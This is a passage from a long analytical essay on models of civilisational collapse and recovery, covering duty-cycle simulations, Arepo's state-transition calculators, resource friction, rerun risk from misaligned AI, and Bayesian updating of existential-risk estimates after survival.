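| Scenario | First run (years) | Later runs (years) | Dormant period (years) | Random collapse, per year |
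|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching: authoritarian, scarce resources | 333 | 50 | 40 | 0.3% |
| Wild West: deregulated and fragmented | 467 | 47 | 70 | 0.1% |
| Golden Age: egalitarian and abundant | No limit | None | None | 0% |
| Living with the Land: low-impact and cyclical | 240 | 24 | 100 | 0% |
| Transhumanism: post-biological | 25,000 | 20,000 | 20 | 0.05% |
| Sword of Damocles: high technology, high risk | 1,600 | 400 | 50 | 0.5% |
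| Restoration: rebuilding after an earlier collapse | 267 | 53 | 60 | 0.1% |
| Ouroboros: repeated collapse and regrowth | 615 | 215 | 70 | 0% |
| Deus Ex Machina: aggressive expansion | 692 | 242 | 70 | 0% |
| Out of Eden: in harmony with nature and machines | No limit | None | None | 0% |

Blanco and colleagues ran each scenario 200 times. They varied the initial stock, the depletion rate, the surviving technology and the recovery fraction by about 5%, and the dormant period by about ten years, but kept the yearly hazard fixed.

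Golden Age and Out of Eden never collapse, so their duty cycle is 1.00. Transhumanism avoids collapse in about two-thirds of its runs and has a duty cycle of 0.99. The other seven scenarios collapse in every run. Deus Ex Machina has a duty cycle of 0.91 and Ouroboros 0.87, and each collapses about twice or less. Restoration collapses seven or eight times and has a duty cycle of 0.57. Big Brother is Watching collapses most often, nearly ten times, but Living with the Land has the lowest duty cycle, 0.38.

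These figures depend on the thousand-year window. After the first collapse, Living with the Land is active for 24 years out of every 124, so the renewal-reward theorem gives it a long-run duty cycle of 19%. The simulated figure is twice as high because it includes the 240 years of the first run. The same calculation lowers Restoration from 57% to 46%, Ouroboros from 87% to 75%, and Deus Ex Machina from 91% to 78%.

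### Which inputs matter most

Blanco and colleagues then took the seven scenarios that always collapse and varied one input at a time: the recovery fraction between 10% and 80%, the depletion rate between 0.1 and 2.5 units a year, the dormant period between 5 and 100 years, and the yearly hazard between zero and 0.5%. The recovery fraction and the depletion rate had the largest effects in every scenario except Sword of Damocles, where the hazard mattered most because the stock would have outlasted the simulation anyway.

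The effects were often abrupt. Ouroboros has three collapses in its thousand simulated years if the recovery fraction is 15% or less, two if it is between 20% and 50%, and one if it is 60%. Blanco and colleagues write that the higher fraction delays the first collapse, but in their equations it has no effect until after that collapse, and it postpones the second beyond the end of the simulation. Some of the abruptness comes from the simulation's fixed length. If the civilisation used 0.8 units a year instead of 1.3, its stock would last exactly 1,000 years and the simulation would show almost no collapses, though the civilisation would still collapse soon afterwards.

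They conclude that using fewer resources may matter at least as much for avoiding collapse as reducing existential hazards. To improve recovery, they suggest measures such as "recovery kits" of essential knowledge and seed banks like the one in Svalbard, which holds over a million samples. They also recommend research on communicating with people in the distant future, so that survivors can understand what they find. People who bury nuclear waste already face this problem.

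The simulations give little support for ranking resources above hazards, though preserving seeds and knowledge sounds sensible. Three of the seven scenarios start with a hazard of zero, so reducing the hazard could not help them. The depletion rate varies by a factor of 25, and at its lowest value no stock runs out within the thousand years. With different scenarios and ranges, the hazard could easily have come first.

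### What the simulation leaves out

Blanco and colleagues derived their values for collapse and recovery from the stories behind the scenarios, using rules of thumb about government, and they acknowledge that the values are not based on empirical observation. A society under one ruler, for instance, keeps 50 to 70% of its technology through a collapse and recovers in 40 to 60 years. The simulation is useful for drawing out the consequences of the stories, but it does not test whether egalitarian societies are more durable. Golden Age never collapses because it uses up no resources and faces no hazards. The closing claim that a civilisation's fate is "less a matter of luck than of design" therefore mostly restates the inputs.

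Some of the numbers also conflict with the stories. Living with the Land is described as a low-impact society, yet it has the highest depletion rate of the ten, 2.5 units a year. Deus Ex Machina and Restoration are described as free of scarcity, but both run out of resources, Deus Ex Machina because it is expanding so fast and Restoration because it is recovering from an earlier disaster.

A more serious problem for studying existential risk is that civilisations in the simulation cannot go extinct. Blanco and colleagues mention "occasional extinction" in the Transhumanism scenario, but in their equations every collapse, including one caused by the existential hazard, ends in recovery after a fixed delay. In renewal terms, the process is recurrent when it should be terminating. The omission matters most where collapses are common. If one collapse in ten killed everybody, only about 35% of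 civilisations would survive ten collapses. Civilisations also cannot reach lasting security, except in the two scenarios that start with it.

Technology has almost no influence on the results either. The sensitivity analysis leaves out the fraction of technology that survives a collapse because changing it had a negligible effect. Technological capacity doesn't enter the equations for resources, hazards or recovery, so a society that keeps 90% of its technology collapses just as often, and recovers just as slowly, as one that keeps 20%. Blanco and colleagues recommend spreading out infrastructure so that more technology survives, but this would make no difference in their model. They also credit stores of knowledge with raising the recovery fraction, but that fraction restores only resources in the equations.

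In practice, technology would affect all three. Better mining and nuclear fusion would enlarge the stock, as Blanco and colleagues note in their limitations, and engineered pathogens would raise the hazard. Technology also determines whether a civilisation is in the time of perils. With the baseline numbers for Living with the Land, technological capacity reaches about 2.4 before the first collapse. The survivors keep a fifth of that and have only 24 years to rebuild before the next collapse. Their capacity peaks at 0.63 in the second run and 0.27 in the third, never returning to its starting value of 1. The simulation counts these runs as active, but they would not be returns to the time of perils if dangerous weapons require something like today's technology.

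### Civilisations that others might see

Duty cycles also affect how many civilisations we should expect to detect. The Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961, estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors. The last factor, L, is how long a civilisation remains detectable. Blanco and colleagues multiply this period by the duty cycle, rather than treating it as one continuous stretch, as people often do. A thousand years of Living with the Land therefore count as about 380 years. If their cycles were independent, two such civilisations would both be active only about 14% of the time.

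Low duty cycles might therefore help explain why astronomers have found no signals, but only if such cycles are common, which cannot be established from ten invented futures for the Earth. Some traces would also outlast the activity that produced them. The industrial gas CFC-12, for example, stays in the atmosphere for about 140 years, longer than any dormant period in the simulation.

Blanco and colleagues distinguish the duty cycle, which covers a civilisation that collapses and recovers, from a "reappearance factor". Other writers have added this factor to the Drake equation for planets where separate civilisations arise one after another over geological time. If humans died out and two more species later built civilisations, the Earth would count as having had three civilisations, however often each had collapsed and recovered.

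## When later runs are harder or easier than the first

MacAskill's recursion gives every run the same odds. The odds might be quite different for a civilisation that rebuilds with exhausted mines, or one that can study the records of an earlier disaster. Blanco and colleagues allow for one such change in their Ouroboros scenario, where the first run can last 615 years and each later one only 215, because every recovery restores 35% of the original stock of resources. If each recovery instead restored 35% of what the previous run had started with, the runs would keep shrinking, lasting 615, 215, 75, 26 years and so on. Their total would never exceed about 950 years, even with infinitely many recoveries.

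Arepo's models are the most developed attempt to work out what a continuing decline would mean for humanity's chances.

### From the farm to the stars

*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* divides the future into seven states. Two of them, extinction and interstellar civilisation, are final. In the survival state, which follows the worst catastrophes, people struggle to stay alive for years or decades. A preindustrial society has the technology of the time before the first industrial revolution. An industrial society has steam engines or their equivalent, but nothing powerful enough to cause its own collapse. The time of perils begins when it acquires weapons that could do this. Civilisation escapes the time of perils by becoming multiplanetary, which means having at least two settlements that could each settle further planets if all the others disappeared. A multiplanetary civilisation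 can still fall back to an earlier state.

In the cyclical model, one of three that Arepo describes, the chances of moving from one state to the next are the same in every run. In the decay model, they can worsen (or improve) with each collapse.

The perils-focused model also divides the time of perils into years of progress. A year of ordinary growth moves civilisation forward one such year, while a recession or a pandemic may move it back a few. Judging by world economic output, Arepo estimated that humanity made about 70 years of progress in the 78 years from 1945 to 2023. Measuring progress this way makes it possible to estimate the harm from small setbacks. Suppose that the time of perils carries a 0.2% risk of collapse each year, and that a collapse would cut the chance of eventual success by a fifth. A depression that sets progress back ten years then adds about a 2% chance of collapse,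 which lowers the expected value of the future by about 0.4%.

Arepo (2023), in *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, added a little of this detail to the simplest model by separating the present time of perils from all future ones. Humanity has already survived the Cuban missile crisis and other nuclear near misses, while a later civilisation would have to survive its own equivalents to get back to today's technology. It would have few or no fossil fuels, but it would have at least one catastrophe to learn from and the remains of at least one advanced civilisation. Arepo also dropped the survival state, because research by Luisa Rodriguez had persuaded Arepo that people would almost certainly get through it.

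### A limited number of attempts

If prospects worsen with every collapse, civilisation has only a limited number of good chances, even if it can start again indefinitely. Suppose the first run has a 40% chance of success, each collapse halves the chance for the next run, and people recover from every collapse. The chance that at least one of the first three runs succeeds is 57%. Later runs, however many there are, raise this to at most 61%. If the chance stayed at 40% for every run, success would be certain in the end.

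*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* calls a civilisation "count-limited" if it would run out of good attempts before it ran out of time. Ord describes a time-limited civilisation, for which a fast recovery is useful because it leaves room for more attempts. For a count-limited one, cutting a dark age from five thousand years to five hundred gains very little. Improving each attempt would help more, as would saving resources that many civilisations could use in turn.

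Phosphorus is Arepo's main example, since crops and people both need it and no other element can replace it. Farming doesn't destroy phosphorus, but it moves it from concentrated rock into lakes and seas, where it is extremely hard to recover. Arepo estimates that reserves would last between 260 and 1,390 years at present rates of use. If each civilisation spends one or two centuries in the time of perils, that is enough for perhaps 2 to 14 civilisations, though 260 years of supply and 200 years of use would be enough for only 1.3. Burning coal, by contrast, destroys it, so leaving some in the ground helps only one later civilisation. It might still be worth leaving if an industrial revolution is nearly impossible without it.

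A limit on attempts would also change which catastrophes are worst. A nuclear war burns cities and scatters the refined metal in them, while a pandemic leaves both intact. If several later civilisations could have used that metal, the war does more lasting damage than a pandemic that kills the same number of people.

With slow decay, mild but permanent harms become important, especially if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. For instance, 200 attempts with a 1% chance each give an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. If accumulating diseases or toxic metals lower the chance per attempt to 0.7%, the overall chance falls to 75%. Arepo lists several harms of this type, including orbital debris and residual climate change, but is very unsure about each of them.

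### What the calculators give

In 2024 Arepo turned the models into two calculators that anyone could run with their own estimates. In the simple one, users enter the chance of moving from each state to each of the others. The table shows Arepo's own early inputs, and its last column gives the resulting chance of eventual success. Moving from the present time of perils straight to a future one means a smaller regression, which destroys much modern technology but leaves the weapons and a good part of industry.

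| State now | Extinction | Preindustrial | Industrial | Future perils | Multiplanetary | Interstellar | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present perils | 7% | 7% | 14% | 21% | 46% | 5% | 52% |
| Future perils | 22% | 22% | 42% | – | 13% | 1% | 28% |
| Industrial | 2% | – | – | 98% | – | – | 27% |
| Preindustrial | 15% | – | 85% | – | – | – | 23% |
| Multiplanetary | 3% | 0% | 1% | 25% | – | 71% | 78% |

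A fall to the preindustrial state lowers the chance of success from 52% to 23%. Extinction would lower it to zero, so the loss from the fall is 56% as large as the loss from extinction. Surprisingly, the depth of the fall makes little difference. The loss is 48% as large as extinction's for a fall to the industrial state, and 47% for the smaller regression.

Arepo expects later runs to go much worse than this one. The present run has a 51% chance of leading straight to a multiplanetary or interstellar civilisation, compared with 14% for later runs. If later times of perils had the same odds as the present one, a fall to the preindustrial state would be only 17% as bad as extinction, because 17% is the chance of dying out before regaining dangerous weapons. Most of the 56% therefore comes from the assumption that later runs are harder.

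Five other people gave Arepo inputs for the simple calculator, some of them off the cuff. The most optimistic set implies a 98% chance of success now and 96% after a fall to the preindustrial state, which makes the fall 2% as bad as extinction. At the other extreme, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research gave figures that imply a 42% chance now and under 2% afterwards, which makes the fall 96% as bad as extinction. The other three sets imply 16%, 19% and 59% on the same measure.

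The full calculator implements the decay and perils-focused models and needs about 65 parameters. Most of them set the shapes of curves, such as the yearly chance of a collapse, which starts near zero early in the time of perils, rises as dangerous technologies arrive, and then levels off. The user can stretch these curves with each collapse, so that later civilisations take longer to develop the same things. Arepo ran a pessimistic and an optimistic case. David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after global disasters, supplied a third set of inputs.

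| Chance of eventual success | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Denkenberger |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the present | 38% | 70% | 62% |
| After a fall to the industrial state | 25% | 69% | 57% |
| After a fall to the preindustrial state | 22% | 59% | 45% |
| Cost of the preindustrial fall, as a share of extinction | 44% | 17% | 27% |

Dividing the third row by the second gives the implied chance that a preindustrial society industrialises again. It is about 88% in Arepo's pessimistic case and 86% in the optimistic one, so the two cases differ mainly in what happens after recovery. In the optimistic case, an industrial society that has collapsed once is almost as likely to succeed as the present one, while in the pessimistic case it is a third less likely to. Denkenberger puts the chance of industrialising again lower than either case, at roughly 79%, but is fairly hopeful about the next time of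 perils.

The full calculator can also estimate the harm from events well short of collapse. A non-nuclear war between great powers does up to 1.9% as much harm as extinction in the pessimistic case and up to 0.15% as much in the optimistic one. On the pessimistic inputs, preventing the Covid pandemic would have been worth about a third of one per cent as much as preventing extinction.

All these figures are guesses by one person or a few people, passed through consistent arithmetic. Arepo, who leans towards the pessimistic case, claims no specialist knowledge and says that the inputs to both calculators are ultimately arbitrary. The defence of the calculators is that anyone who works only on preventing extinction is already guessing, without writing it down, that lesser catastrophes do little lasting harm. That is a good reason to use such a calculator, but not to trust any particular output,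 since the outputs range from 2% to 96%.

The largest gap in Arepo's model is its treatment of AI. Arepo expects very advanced AI to lead quickly to extinction, to lasting security, or to a world much like the present one with a powerful new tool. The first two would happen soon after its invention or not at all, so they don't fit a curve of annual risk that every new civilisation goes through. Arepo hoped to split each state into one before and one after such AI arrives, but left this out of the first release and suggested adding extra extinction risk to the present run in the meantime. MacAskill's model represents the repeated AI transition well, but doesn't include coal, metal or the length of a run.

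### The apple tree

Later runs may be harder because people will already have used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) raised the possibility that this would prevent them from regaining present levels of technology. Arepo extends the worry to getting beyond that level.

A civilisation that lives on the fruit of one very tall apple tree illustrates how later runs can be harder. People pick the lowest apples first and build longer ladders as they need them. If they lose their ladders, the next civilisation starts with short ones and finds no apples on the low branches. The apples represent resources such as fossil fuels and fissile materials, which people consume, and copper and fresh water, which they disperse or pollute.

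Arepo expresses this as friction, the factor by which progress slows after each collapse. Let r be the yearly risk of collapse, N the number of years that the first time of perils takes, and F the friction. The chance that run number k gets through without a collapse is then

(1 − r)^(N × F^(k − 1)).

With a friction of 4, the second civilisation takes four times as long as the first to get through the same stage, and the third takes sixteen times as long. The yearly risk stays the same, but each later civilisation faces it for longer. The table sets N at 155 years, counted from 1945, which matches a forecast that gives roughly even odds of a self-sustaining Mars colony by 2100.

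| Run | 0.1% risk per year | 0.3% risk per year | 1.6% risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present run, with 75 years left | 93% | 80% | 30% |
| Second run, no friction | 86% | 63% | 8% |
| Second run, friction of 1.4 | 80% | 52% | 3% |
| Second run, friction of 4 | 54% | 16% | Under 0.1% |
| Second run, friction of 16 | 8% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Part of the loss arises because the second run, whatever its resources, has to repeat the eighty years that the present one has already survived. At a yearly risk of 0.3%, this alone lowers the chance from 80% to 63%. Friction accounts for the rest of the loss. Arepo thinks the right value for friction is very hard to estimate even to within a factor of ten, and based the three values only loosely on how much energy different sources return for each unit of energy spent obtaining it.

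These are the chances of success in the next run, though, and not the chances of ever succeeding. If people always recover, a friction of 1.4 leaves room for several more decent attempts. At a yearly risk of 0.3%, the chance that at least one later run succeeds is 84%, and a collapse today costs only about 13% as much as extinction. With a friction of 4 the third run is already close to hopeless, the chance of ever succeeding is 16%, and a collapse costs about 81%. The argument needs friction to be substantial, and it is more sensitive to that number than the table suggests. (Arepo's own tables overstate the effect of mild friction. A factor of 1.4 takes until the fifth civilisation to build up to 4 and until the ninth to reach 16, while the tables put these points at the fourth and fifth.)

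### Does scarcity last beyond recovery?

Michael Dickens objected in a reply to the essay that the apple tree analogy shows that rebuilding the tall ladders would be hard, but not that life would be harder once people had rebuilt them. Arepo accepted this as a good point. If scarcity only delays the return of industry, it lengthens a period without nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, when the danger is low and mostly natural. The formula requires scarcity to slow progress during the time of perils itself.

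A society that must put more of its people and energy into growing food and extracting metal may have less of both to spare for research, and the same shortage could persist all the way to space travel. But each new energy source that works as well as coal eases this shortage. One reader asked why a civilisation couldn't leave the next one better off, for example by scattering durable energy technology around the world. Arepo replied that windmills, solar panels and reactors need constant maintenance and would mostly stop working within a couple of generations. Survivors could instead inherit the knowledge of how to build them.

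People rebuilding would also inherit a lot of scrap. Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested informally that a second civilisation might develop as easily as the first, or more easily, because so much metal has already been mined and refined. Arepo agrees that scrap would help but expects the benefit to be small and short-lived. One railway can serve a whole ore deposit, while scrap is scattered over hundreds of miles. Recycling also loses material. If people melt their metal down every ten years and lose 5% each time, about half of it is gone after 130 years.

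Arepo also thinks that much of the world's refined metal would corrode into thinly spread particles within about 500 years. The evidence is poor. It comes from a passage in Alan Weisman's *The World Without Us* that describes a suburb after five centuries, with aluminium dishwasher parts and stainless steel cookware still lying among the trees. Arepo admits that good figures on corrosion are hard to find. A second civilisation that industrialised within a few centuries could plausibly have plenty of usable metal. A third could count on much less, so the leftover metal would only delay the decline.

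Long gaps have some advantages too. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* points out that after ten thousand years the excess carbon dioxide would have left the atmosphere and forests would have grown back. A civilisation that rebuilds quickly has to cope with the damaged climate, but it can use scrap that would no longer be available after a long gap.

A deeper limitation is that friction affects risk only by changing how long a run takes. The formula includes state risk but no transition risk. That is reasonable for nuclear war, but if the main danger lies in creating superintelligent AI, a slow second run would face that danger once, just as a fast one would. Scarcity would then add nuclear and biological risk by lengthening the approach, and leave the largest risk roughly unchanged. Arepo concedes that the whole argument is irrelevant if human-level AI arrives in not much more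 than a decade, kills everyone if it goes wrong, and solves all our other problems if it goes well.

Scarcity might change the yearly risk. Charlie Guthmann, another reader, suggested that a society without much coal or oil would have to be more sustainable to grow at all, and might therefore be less prone to collapse. He also suggested that the risk could be higher if the old civilisation's nuclear weapons still worked while the new one struggled to rebuild.

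### Lessons and luck

People who had lost a civilisation might take more care with the next. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* allows that this could make the early reruns more likely to succeed than the present run, though the effect would presumably fade as collapses became a familiar part of history. MacAskill gives this little weight. He doesn't think the Spanish flu of 1918 left the world better prepared for Covid-19, let alone that the plagues of Justinian's time did. A reader disagreed, and thought the response to Covid, including the rapid development of vaccines, was probably better than it would have been if the world had never had a major pandemic.

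Both may be right about Covid, but neither Covid nor the flu is much like the collapse of a civilisation. The flu killed a few per cent of the world's people and left governments in place. A collapse would make a far deeper impression on survivors, but their descendants would need to remember the lesson until they had rebuilt, which could take centuries.

MacAskill's separate reason for expecting a more dangerous rerun is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. If today's society is handling the danger from AI better than most societies would at the same stage, a society that reached that stage after a collapse would probably do worse. MacAskill thinks today's society is on course to do unusually well, though he calls this a low bar.

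In his example, the existential risk from AI is 5% in the present run and 20% in a rerun, and the chance of a setback after AI arrives is 10%. The possibility of a rerun adds 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2 percentage points, to the total risk, which is about 40% of the original risk. If the rerun were no more dangerous than the first run, it would add only about half a point.

Earlier catastrophes matter more under the same numbers. If the risk is the same in both runs, a setback before the AI transition only delays it. If the setback replaces a 5% risk with a 20% one, the chance of surviving the transition falls from 95% to 80%, a loss 16% as large as the loss from extinction.

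The result then depends on whether the present society is better than average. Someone who thought it was doing unusually badly could swap the two figures, putting the risk at 20% now and 5% in a rerun. A setback after the transition would then add only 0.4 points, and one before it would raise the chance of survival from 80% to 95%. We have only one industrial civilisation to observe, so nobody can measure the average that a second one would regress towards.

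The survivors' institutions could differ for reasons other than luck. Survivors might inherit dangerous technology without the habits and rules that had developed around it, or a harsh struggle for resources might favour harsh rulers. MacAskill adds that setbacks after the arrival of AI are more likely in a liberal world than in an authoritarian one, presumably because more people in a liberal world have the power to cause a disaster. The societies that collapse would therefore tend to be better than the average society with advanced AI. This affects the quality of the eventual future more than the chance of surviving to see it.

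### What survivors would know about AI

If humanity had built safe superintelligent AI before a setback, the survivors might be able to build it again with much less risk. If they kept enough knowledge to lower the rerun risk from 17% to 5%, such a setback would do a twentieth as much lasting damage as extinction, instead of a sixth. MacAskill, who credits Davidson with raising the issue, expects most of this knowledge to disappear unless somebody deliberately saves it.

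His first reason is that nearly all of it is digital. The solid-state drives in computers may begin to lose data after a few years without power. Hard drives keep data for longer, but after decades of disuse they often need specialist work before they will run. A few archives aim to last much longer, such as the Arctic Code Vault, which holds software on film designed to survive for 500 to 1,000 years. Newer media such as quartz glass and DNA may also last, but people would need sophisticated equipment to read them.

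Survivors who recovered an AI system's files would still need working computers to run them. Capacitors dry out, soldered joints crack, and some machines won't start without authorisation from a company's server. By the time anyone could power a data centre again, most of its equipment might no longer work, and survivors would have to reinvent much of the computer industry before they could restart the old system.

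MacAskill's third reason is that much of the expertise was never written down. Researchers know which training methods worked, what failed, and how to interpret strange behaviour in a model. Practical skills such as small-scale farming would survive because many people have them, but only a small community specialises in alignment research. If that community had a thousand members and a catastrophe killed 99% of people at random, about ten would be left, and they would probably have to spend their time finding food.

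Several readers of MacAskill's draft were more hopeful. One argued that the lifespan of a single drive matters little because files are so easy to copy. Data can pass from one device to the next as long as somebody is still making devices, just as human DNA has outlasted the people who carried it. Another reader thought that the most important ideas would fit into a small book, which needs no electricity. This reader was imagining a recovery of less than a century, while MacAskill describes power grids staying down for decades and almost all unmaintained archives decaying. Much of the disagreement is about how deep the collapse would be, which matters because knowledge, like scrap metal, is most useful to survivors who rebuild quickly.

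Putz's case for optimism is based on incentives. Many of today's richest people saw early that some technology would be important. In a rebuilt world, old records would show which technologies had paid off, so investors and scientists would have strong reasons beyond historical curiosity to decipher them. They would also get better at reading old drives over time, and would be best at it when they were close to building advanced AI, which is when they would most need the old research on controlling it.

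Survivors might also rediscover the alignment methods they had lost. One reader pointed out that some current alignment methods, such as those based on reinforcement learning, closely resemble the methods that make AI systems capable. If this is also true of the methods that work for superintelligence, people who relearned how to build it would probably relearn how to align it too.

That possibility affects which losses would be most dangerous. In MacAskill's pessimistic case, survivors lose almost everything. Another reader suggested that it would be worse to lose the knowledge of how to align AI but keep the knowledge of how to build it, then wondered whether still knowing how to build it might help by letting people do useful safety research earlier. MacAskill proposes printing the main findings on acid-free paper or microfilm, or etching them in metal, and storing copies in several places.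 He thinks this would cost very little for what it might achieve.

Putz expects that, in almost any case, people would still know that the old civilisation had built something like human-level AI. Governments would know from early on that it was possible, and might use that knowledge to prepare. But investors would know it too, and could fund AI much earlier and more confidently than their predecessors did. The second race to build it might then be faster than the first.

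## Whether surviving once is evidence about the next run

Anyone who reaches a second run has already survived one, and this may show that the danger was smaller than people feared. If so, multiplying the same risk across runs, as MacAskill's recursion does, overstates the chance of eventual failure.

### Two kinds of coin

A commenter on MacAskill's draft, who posts as Simon, made this objection by comparing two coins. One is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. Before the first toss, each has a 50% chance of landing heads. If both land heads, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, while the other is certain to land heads again.

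Simon calls the first kind of risk "chancy" and the second "merely uncertain", and argues that only chancy risks carry any rerun risk. Aligning superintelligent AI might be merely uncertain. Perhaps brute force with enough data always works, and we just don't know that yet. If humanity succeeded once this way, it would have learned that the method always works, and it would succeed again after a setback.

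Counting survival as evidence about the next run could remove the whole effect that MacAskill describes. In his example with a first-run risk of 17%, the rerun adds 1.4 percentage points if that 17% reflects pure chance, but nothing if it reflects pure ignorance about a fixed fact.

Ord called this "a key point", because the probabilities people give for many existential risks mainly express ignorance. The distinction matters when the same danger recurs, though it sometimes makes no difference to a single decision, since somebody betting on the first toss should accept the same odds on either coin. Ord added that many cases mix chance and ignorance. For example, somebody might give some credence to each of three chances of catastrophe, 1%, 10% and 50%.

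Chance in this sense doesn't require the world to be random. The flick of a thumb may completely determine how a coin lands, but the next flick will be different. Whether surviving once is evidence about the next run depends on which causes of success or failure would stay the same and which would vary.

### Between the two coins

The in-between cases need a way to update on survival. titotal (2024), in *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, illustrates one with a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the chance of heads on the first toss is 50%. After three heads in a row, biases towards heads are more probable, and the chance of a fourth is 80%. titotal, a pseudonymous writer, stresses the need to keep the whole distribution over biases. The 80% alone isn't enough to work out how far the next toss should move the estimate.

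A beta distribution is a convenient way to describe beliefs about an unknown probability. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). Each run that civilisation survives adds 1 to b, so the expected risk after one survival is a/(a + b + 1). All the beliefs in the table start with an expected risk of 10%.

| Belief about the risk per run | Expected risk after one survival | After ten survivals | Chance of surviving ten runs |
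|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10% | 10% | 10% | 35% |
| Beta(10, 90) | 9.9% | 9.1% | 37% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 9.1% | 5.0% | 47% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 5.0% | 0.9% | 74% |
| Either 0% or 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Somebody with a Beta(10, 90) prior is fairly sure that the risk is within a few percentage points of 10%, so they learn almost nothing from surviving once. Beta(1, 9) is much more spread out. Beta(0.1, 0.9) is close to the all-or-nothing coin, with about a 62% chance that the risk is below 1% and an 8% chance that it is above 50%.

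For any distribution, not only a beta, the expected risk after one survival is m − V/(1 − m), where m is the mean and V is the variance, a measure of spread. The wider the spread, the more reassuring it is to survive. If the 17% in MacAskill's example came from a beta distribution whose a and b added up to 1, as they do in Beta(0.1, 0.9), the rerun risk would be 8.5%. The rerun would then add 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.4, and a setback after the transition would be about a twelfth as bad as extinction instead of a sixth.

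Beliefs about AI often look more like the bottom of the table than the top. titotal imagines Harriet, who gives 5% credence to the theory that AI is almost certain to kill everybody. She gives 70% to the theory that humanity will probably take adequate precautions and the risk is about 1%. She gives the other 25% to the theory that true general AI is still a century away and today's systems are nearly harmless. Her overall risk is 5.7%, and 5 percentage points of that come from the first theory. If humanity built superintelligent AI within a few decades and survived, that would almost rule out the first and third theories. Harriet should then put the risk of a rerun at about 1%, down from 5.7%.

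titotal's cosmologist is even less certain. Asked for the risk that our universe is a simulation and that somebody will switch it off, he spreads his credence evenly over a hundred orders of magnitude, from 1 in 10^100 up to certainty. His average comes to 1 in 230, nearly all of it from the 1% credence that the risk is above one in ten. If civilisation faced this danger once per run, a single survival would halve the figure to about 1 in 460, and ten would reduce it to about 1 in 2,500. Multiplying 1 in 230 across many runs would therefore be badly wrong.

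### What fixed facts do to the first run

MacAskill accepted that the risk from misaligned AI should be lower in a rerun than in the first run. But he pointed out that the same reasoning lowers the value of working on alignment now. If an AI takeover is very likely or very unlikely whatever anybody does, the work changes little. The work matters most if the likelihood is somewhere in between, and in that case a rerun is still dangerous.

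Suppose there is an 80% chance that a takeover can't happen, a 5% chance that nothing can prevent it, and a 15% chance that the risk is one in three. The overall risk is 10%, but work today can affect only the last possibility, which contributes 5 percentage points. If humanity survives, the second possibility is ruled out, the probability of the third falls from 15% to 11%, and the expected risk in a rerun is 3.7%. As MacAskill argued, uncertainty about which possibility is true lowers both the risk that work today can reduce and the rerun risk. In this example, it halves the first and cuts the second by almost two-thirds.

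His answer is less convincing if the fixed fact is about a method. Whether a particular way of aligning AI works on superintelligence may be settled already, but researchers can test it, find that it fails and use a better one. Their work would then be very valuable in the first run, and survivors might face little danger in the second, but only if they still had the better method or could rediscover it. Peter Salib connected this to his earlier suggestion that people relearning how to build superintelligence might also relearn how to align it.

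Another reader objected to MacAskill's lack of interest in worlds where a takeover is very unlikely. In those worlds, pandemics, wars and other catastrophes would have much more influence on whether humanity flourishes.

### Why the average hazard falls

Uncertainty has the same effect on risk per century. A commenter on Huda's model in *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* noted that Ord's estimates include uncertainty about the underlying rate. Compounding them as if the rate were known overestimates how quickly risk builds up.

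Suppose that the risk per century is constant and equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The expected risk this century is 10%. If humanity survives ten centuries, the lower figure becomes much more credible, and the expected risk in the next century falls to about 3%. At the start, the chance of surviving all ten is 51%, compared with 35% if the risk is known to be 10%. The chance of surviving a hundred centuries is 18% if the risk is uncertain and about 1 in 38,000 if it is known to be 10%. The long-run chance of survival depends almost entirely on how likely the 1% figure is to be right.

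Uncertainty about the risk also changes the value of the future. In Thorstad's basic model, a future with a constant 10% risk is worth nine centuries like this one. In the uncertain case, the future is worth about 52, the average of 99 at the lower risk and about 4 at the higher. The results differ because calculating the value at the average risk is not the same as averaging the values at each possible risk.

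Demographers find the same pattern in human populations. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) credits Vaupel and Yashin (1985) with showing that when individuals have different but constant hazards, the population's hazard falls over time, because frail people tend to die first and leave mostly robust survivors. The 2026 paper applies this to the high death rate of early childhood by modelling children as carrying different numbers of lethal "clocks", each with a constant chance of going off. Children with many clocks tend to die early, so the average danger falls with age even though no clock becomes less dangerous.

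For a single civilisation, "frail" and "robust" describe possible worlds. The expected risk falls because survival rules out some of the frail ones, not because anyone has made the world safer. It can fall even while the danger grows. If the 1% and 19% risks both rose by a hundredth of their value every century, each would be about 10% higher after ten centuries, yet the expected risk would still drop from 10% to about 3%.

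### The Lindy effect

Some things have longer expected futures the longer they have already lasted. This is the Lindy effect, and people usually apply it to things that don't wear out, such as technologies. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which is about how long signs of technology last on other worlds, states it as

E[X − L | X ≥ L] = aL.

X is the total lifetime, L is the age reached so far, and a is a positive constant. If a is 1, something that has lasted 500 years should last another 500 on average. The law implies that lifetimes follow a power law, so very long lifetimes are much more common than they would be under a constant hazard.

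An unknown but constant hazard can produce almost exactly this behaviour. Suppose our beliefs about the hazard follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 10% per century and a shape parameter of 2. The chance of surviving t centuries is then (20/(20 + t))². After t centuries, the expected remaining lifetime is 20 + t centuries, so each century civilisation survives adds a century to its expected future. If we knew that the hazard was 10% per century, the expected future would be ten centuries however long civilisation had lasted.

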